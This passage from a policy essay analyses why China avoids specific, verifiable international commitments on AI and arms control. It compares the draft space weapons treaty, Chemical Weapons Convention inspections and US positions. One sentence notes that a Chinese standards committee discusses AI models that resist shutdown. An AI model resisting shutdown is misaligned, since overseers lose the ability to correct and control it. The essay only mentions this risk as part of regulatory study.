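Another explanation is that China avoids duties that would give outsiders access, or that it could not trust others to keep. In an article that Geopolitechs reports, the Beijing Daily journalist Jin Liang argues that military AI involves such sensitive secrets that any rule would be extremely hard to verify, and that each country fears its rivals would cheat. He applies this argument to both China and the United States.

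Su Jinyuan, a law professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, makes a related argument about space weapons in *Space Arms Control* (2015). He says that how easily states can verify compliance with a duty affects whether they accept it. He considers on-site inspection unrealistic in space because governments guard their activities there so closely.

If distrust of verification drives Chinese policy, China should propose treaties without inspections and stay out of treaties that have them. Its draft treaty on space weapons does leave out inspections, but China also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes them.

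### The draft treaty on weapons in outer space

China and Russia presented their draft treaty in 2008 to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, and revised it in 2014. The revised text, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2014), would bind the parties not to place weapons in outer space and not to use or threaten force against each other's space objects. It includes definitions, but Article V leaves verification to a possible later protocol and makes confidence-building measures voluntary unless the parties agree otherwise.

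The draft would delegate some authority to an "executive organization," which would hear complaints and could convene the parties, decide that one had violated the treaty, and refer the case to the General Assembly or the Security Council. But the organization would have no inspectors, and China and Russia could veto any action in the Security Council. Even so, the draft would delegate more authority than anything China has proposed for AI safety.

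The United States rejected the revised draft in September 2014. According to the journalist Jeff Foust, its ambassador, Robert Wood, objected that the draft lacked verification and left countries free to develop and stockpile anti-satellite weapons on the ground. A country could build such weapons, keep them ready, leave the treaty with six months' notice and then deploy them.

The 2014 draft would apparently have permitted China's own anti-satellite test of January 2007. A missile launched from Sichuan destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite and created an estimated 35,000 pieces of debris, according to Britt (2024), in *The PPWT and Ongoing Challenges to Arms Control in Space*. The missile came from the ground and did not go into orbit, so it was not a weapon placed in space. Destroying the satellite would not have counted as a use of force either, because the draft defines force as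 action against another state's objects and the satellite was China's own.

In slides defending the draft, Liu Wei writes that it bans behaviour "rather than the weapon itself" and that verification is "not indispensable". Liu cites the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as proof. The convention is an awkward example, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it. The U.S. State Department (2025) also has a section on China in its review of compliance with the convention.

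Britt opposes the draft but gives a better defence of it. He points out that nobody can inspect satellites in orbit, and that a satellite built to repair others could also destroy them. Any treaty on space weapons would have this problem, and he finds few alternative proposals. Shephard Media's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty* reports that, at a later session in Geneva, the Russian and Chinese delegates urged Washington to work with them on a text that everyone could accept.

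In December 2025, 123 states voted for a UN resolution urging an early start to work based on the draft, and 52 voted against. The draft therefore has more support than The Strategist reports. The Strategist says few states have backed it and suggests that China's AI diplomacy could have the same result. But China could win such votes for years without getting a treaty, because the text would enter into force only after all five permanent members of the Security Council had ratified it. That condition protects China from being bound when the United States is not, and makes the treaty safe for China to propose.

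### The inspections China accepted

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, including their development. Members declare any weapons and their relevant industrial plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to declared sites. China ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. According to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, China declared a small former weapons programme and destroyed its production facilities under verification.

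China's inspection burden is large. In 2008 it reported 1,737 industrial facilities open to inspection, about a third of the world total. By March 2025 it had received 710 inspections, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Even so, *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025), also from the ministry, calls the OPCW "one of the most universal and effective international organizations" in its field.

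China accepts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not reject inspection on principle, but it had unusually good reasons to accept it in this case. By some estimates, Japan carried out roughly 2,000 chemical attacks in China between 1937 and 1945. It also left behind about 700,000 munitions, which the convention obliges it to destroy. China's rivals admit the same inspectors, and chemical weapons probably offer little to a country that has nuclear weapons.

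Military AI is different on nearly every point. China wants it, and no rival has offered to open its own systems to inspection. It is also harder to verify than a stock of a listed chemical, whose drums inspectors can count, because an army can change a weapon's software as soon as inspectors leave. Civilian AI might be easier to monitor, since data centres are hard to hide and China's draft export rules already classify models by parameters and computing operations.

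Chinese policy on inspection has also changed before. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and domestic influences on China's arms control and nonproliferation policies*, note that from 1992 China signed three major treaties it had attacked for years: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Johnston, in *Social States*, traces the shift between 1980 and 2000 partly to contact with foreign diplomats, using evidence from several arms control forums, including the CCW.

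If Johnston's mechanism works for AI, China's promises should become more restrictive as its officials attend more meetings. So far they mostly haven't. One possible reason is that in the 1990s China was joining institutions that others had built, whereas now it can build its own.

China has also resisted more specific rules within the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2021 it opposed a decision stating that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. With Russia, Iran and Syria, it argued that the treaty lets each state choose its own methods, as the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) records. China acted similarly on military AI, where it accepted general principles and then declined the texts that set them out in detail.

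### Room to develop weapons and industry

China may also want to keep its own programmes unconstrained. Gerald Mako and Jin both make this point, Mako to criticise China and Jin to defend it.

The best evidence for this view is that China's treaty proposals tend to restrict what states may do with a weapon while leaving them free to develop it. China's 2018 proposal would have banned the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, and the draft space treaty allows ground-based anti-satellite missiles. China has also proposed a treaty on mutual no-first-use of nuclear weapons, which would not require states to give up any warheads. *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals* (Woolf, Sokov and Dai, 2024) assesses this plan and others from American, Russian and Chinese perspectives.

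AI Frontiers concludes that China ranks frontier safety below AI development and economic growth, both at home and abroad. The Chinese companies' domestic pledge is consistent with this, since it has no clause on halting development. Regulators' delays to chatbot launches in 2023 are less consistent with it.

This explanation does not easily account for why China also declined texts that would have left its freedom almost intact, such as Pathways and the Seoul ministers' statement. A dislike of scrutiny explains those refusals better.

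### Divided institutions in Beijing

China's diplomats, regulators, research institutes and armed forces have different interests, and vague wording lets them all agree. AI Frontiers makes this argument about the China AI Safety and Development Association. In 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision system", which many observers expected to become a national testing body. Instead, the government created the Association, whose members have overlapping claims to expertise.

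If division is the main cause, domestic experts should be more specific than diplomats, and follow-through should be slow. Both are true for the most severe risks. The standards committee TC260 discusses models that resist shutdown, which the foreign ministry's proposals do not mention.

But Beijing can coordinate when its leaders have decided what they want. It ratified the WAICO agreement in under four months. To carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, it set up a joint body of ministries, an implementation office and local agencies in the provinces. The foreign ministry's *Statements and Documents* shows that in 2026 one official, Sun Xiaobo, was both head of the arms control department and coordinator for AI affairs, so the ministry was not divided between the two areas either.

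Internal division may explain delay and vague wording, but it does not explain why China so often does not endorse the more specific texts. Perhaps the armed forces object to scrutiny and the diplomats defer to them, but outsiders have no good evidence on whether this is so.

### Is China unusual?

China may be behaving as major powers do. China and the United States both declined Pathways, and no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution on nuclear command. In 2008, the Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons* pointed out that neither China nor the United States had ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty more than a decade after its negotiation. In a statement that the Conference on Disarmament circulated, the United States called the constraints of New START, its nuclear arms treaty with Russia, "unacceptable".

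Jin's account of American motives closely resembles Western accounts of China's. He says Washington wants to protect its technological lead, avoid transparency and look like a "responsible user of AI" without accepting real limits. The Strategist accuses Beijing of nearly the same things, and both accounts are probably partly right.

Shared reluctance does not explain why the two governments so often take different positions, as they did in Seoul and Paris. Washington now objects to global governance of AI in principle, while Beijing supports it in general but backs away when the wording becomes specific.

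Distrust between the United States and China makes these problems worse. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's AI safety association, on a trade blacklist. The listing does not forbid technical exchanges, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage them. A month later, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that the two countries should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI".

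No single explanation covers every case. A desire for influence best explains what China proposes, while a wish to keep its options open and avoid scrutiny best explains what it declines. The American record suggests that neither motive is unique to China.

It is harder to tell whether China fears one-sided inspection or any inspection at all. The United States could test this by offering to let the same inspectors into American and Chinese laboratories to check how developers test for biological misuse, though it has made no such offer in public. Neither military would lose a weapon it wanted. China would have good reason to accept if it mainly feared being inspected alone, but would refuse if it wanted secrecy for its own sake.

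### Does it matter whether a promise is binding?

One could reasonably object to measuring commitments by their legal force, because governments break treaties and sometimes keep purely political promises. The Chemical Weapons Convention has clear duties and inspectors, yet the U.S. State Department's 2024 report certifies four of its parties, Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria, as non-compliant. The report says Russia used Novichok nerve agents in assassination attempts in 2018 and 2020.

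The report puts China in a different category, with a suspicion rather than a finding of violation. The United States "cannot certify" that China has met its obligations, because of Chinese research on toxins and on drugs such as fentanyl that could have military uses. The Washington Times (2025) described the following year's report more strongly, writing that China "appears to be violating" the treaty. American suspicions have been wrong or overstated before. According to NTI, the State Department concluded in 2001 that China had an active offensive programme, but ten years later judged China's declaration of its past programme to be accurate.

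By contrast, the United States promised in April 2022 to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. The promise is not legally binding, but eight other countries had made the same one by the time Britt wrote, and the United States has conducted no known test since. Britt argues that narrow promises like this achieve more than a comprehensive treaty could, and may help lead to one.

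Non-binding texts are not always easier to agree on, though. Britt also describes a European code of conduct for space that collapsed after six years of revision and negotiation, even though it was voluntary and allowed countries to destroy satellites for safety reasons.

The promise on anti-satellite tests works partly because everyone would notice a breach. A destructive test leaves debris that other countries can track, and it is clear who launched the missile. Precision and visibility matter at least as much here as legal form, and most AI commitments, binding or not, do badly on both. Bletchley's promise to "intensify and sustain" cooperation, for example, is so vague that a government proves little by keeping it.

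Legal force still makes a difference. A treaty can fund inspectors and set out a procedure for governments that suspect a violation. A state that wants to leave normally has to announce it, as the United States did when it withdrew from two arms control treaties in Trump's first term, citing Russian violations. The United States could vote against the UN's nuclear resolution without first withdrawing from the nonbinding REAIM Blueprint.

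An AI commitment does not have to start as a treaty to be useful. Other governments would learn more if a country promised to publish, by a fixed date, which dangerous abilities its largest developers test for than if it ratified an agreement that requires no tests.

### What outsiders can see of compliance

Evidence on the civilian promises is thin. China has kept its seat on the panel behind the International AI Safety Report, but no independent body has counted its training workshops, and its companies publish few safety results.

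There is almost no evidence on whether the military promises have been kept. Outsiders cannot tell whether China or the United States has kept the Lima promise, because neither shows others how its nuclear command works. The lack of a disaster proves little, since a badly supervised system could run for years before its first serious error.

The US Defense Department publishes its directive on autonomy in weapons, so other governments can at least quote its rules back to it. But they can't see how a particular unit sets up its software, how long an operator has to approve a target, or how often operators simply accept the software's recommendations. Outsiders have even less information to compare with China's promises.

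Using a weapon in war does not necessarily reveal whether a state has kept its commitments. Chemical inspectors can find traces of a nerve agent weeks after an attack. Investigators may learn from a drone's wreckage who built it, but rarely whether a person chose the target. That information is in the operator's records, and none of the military AI texts requires an army to hand them over.
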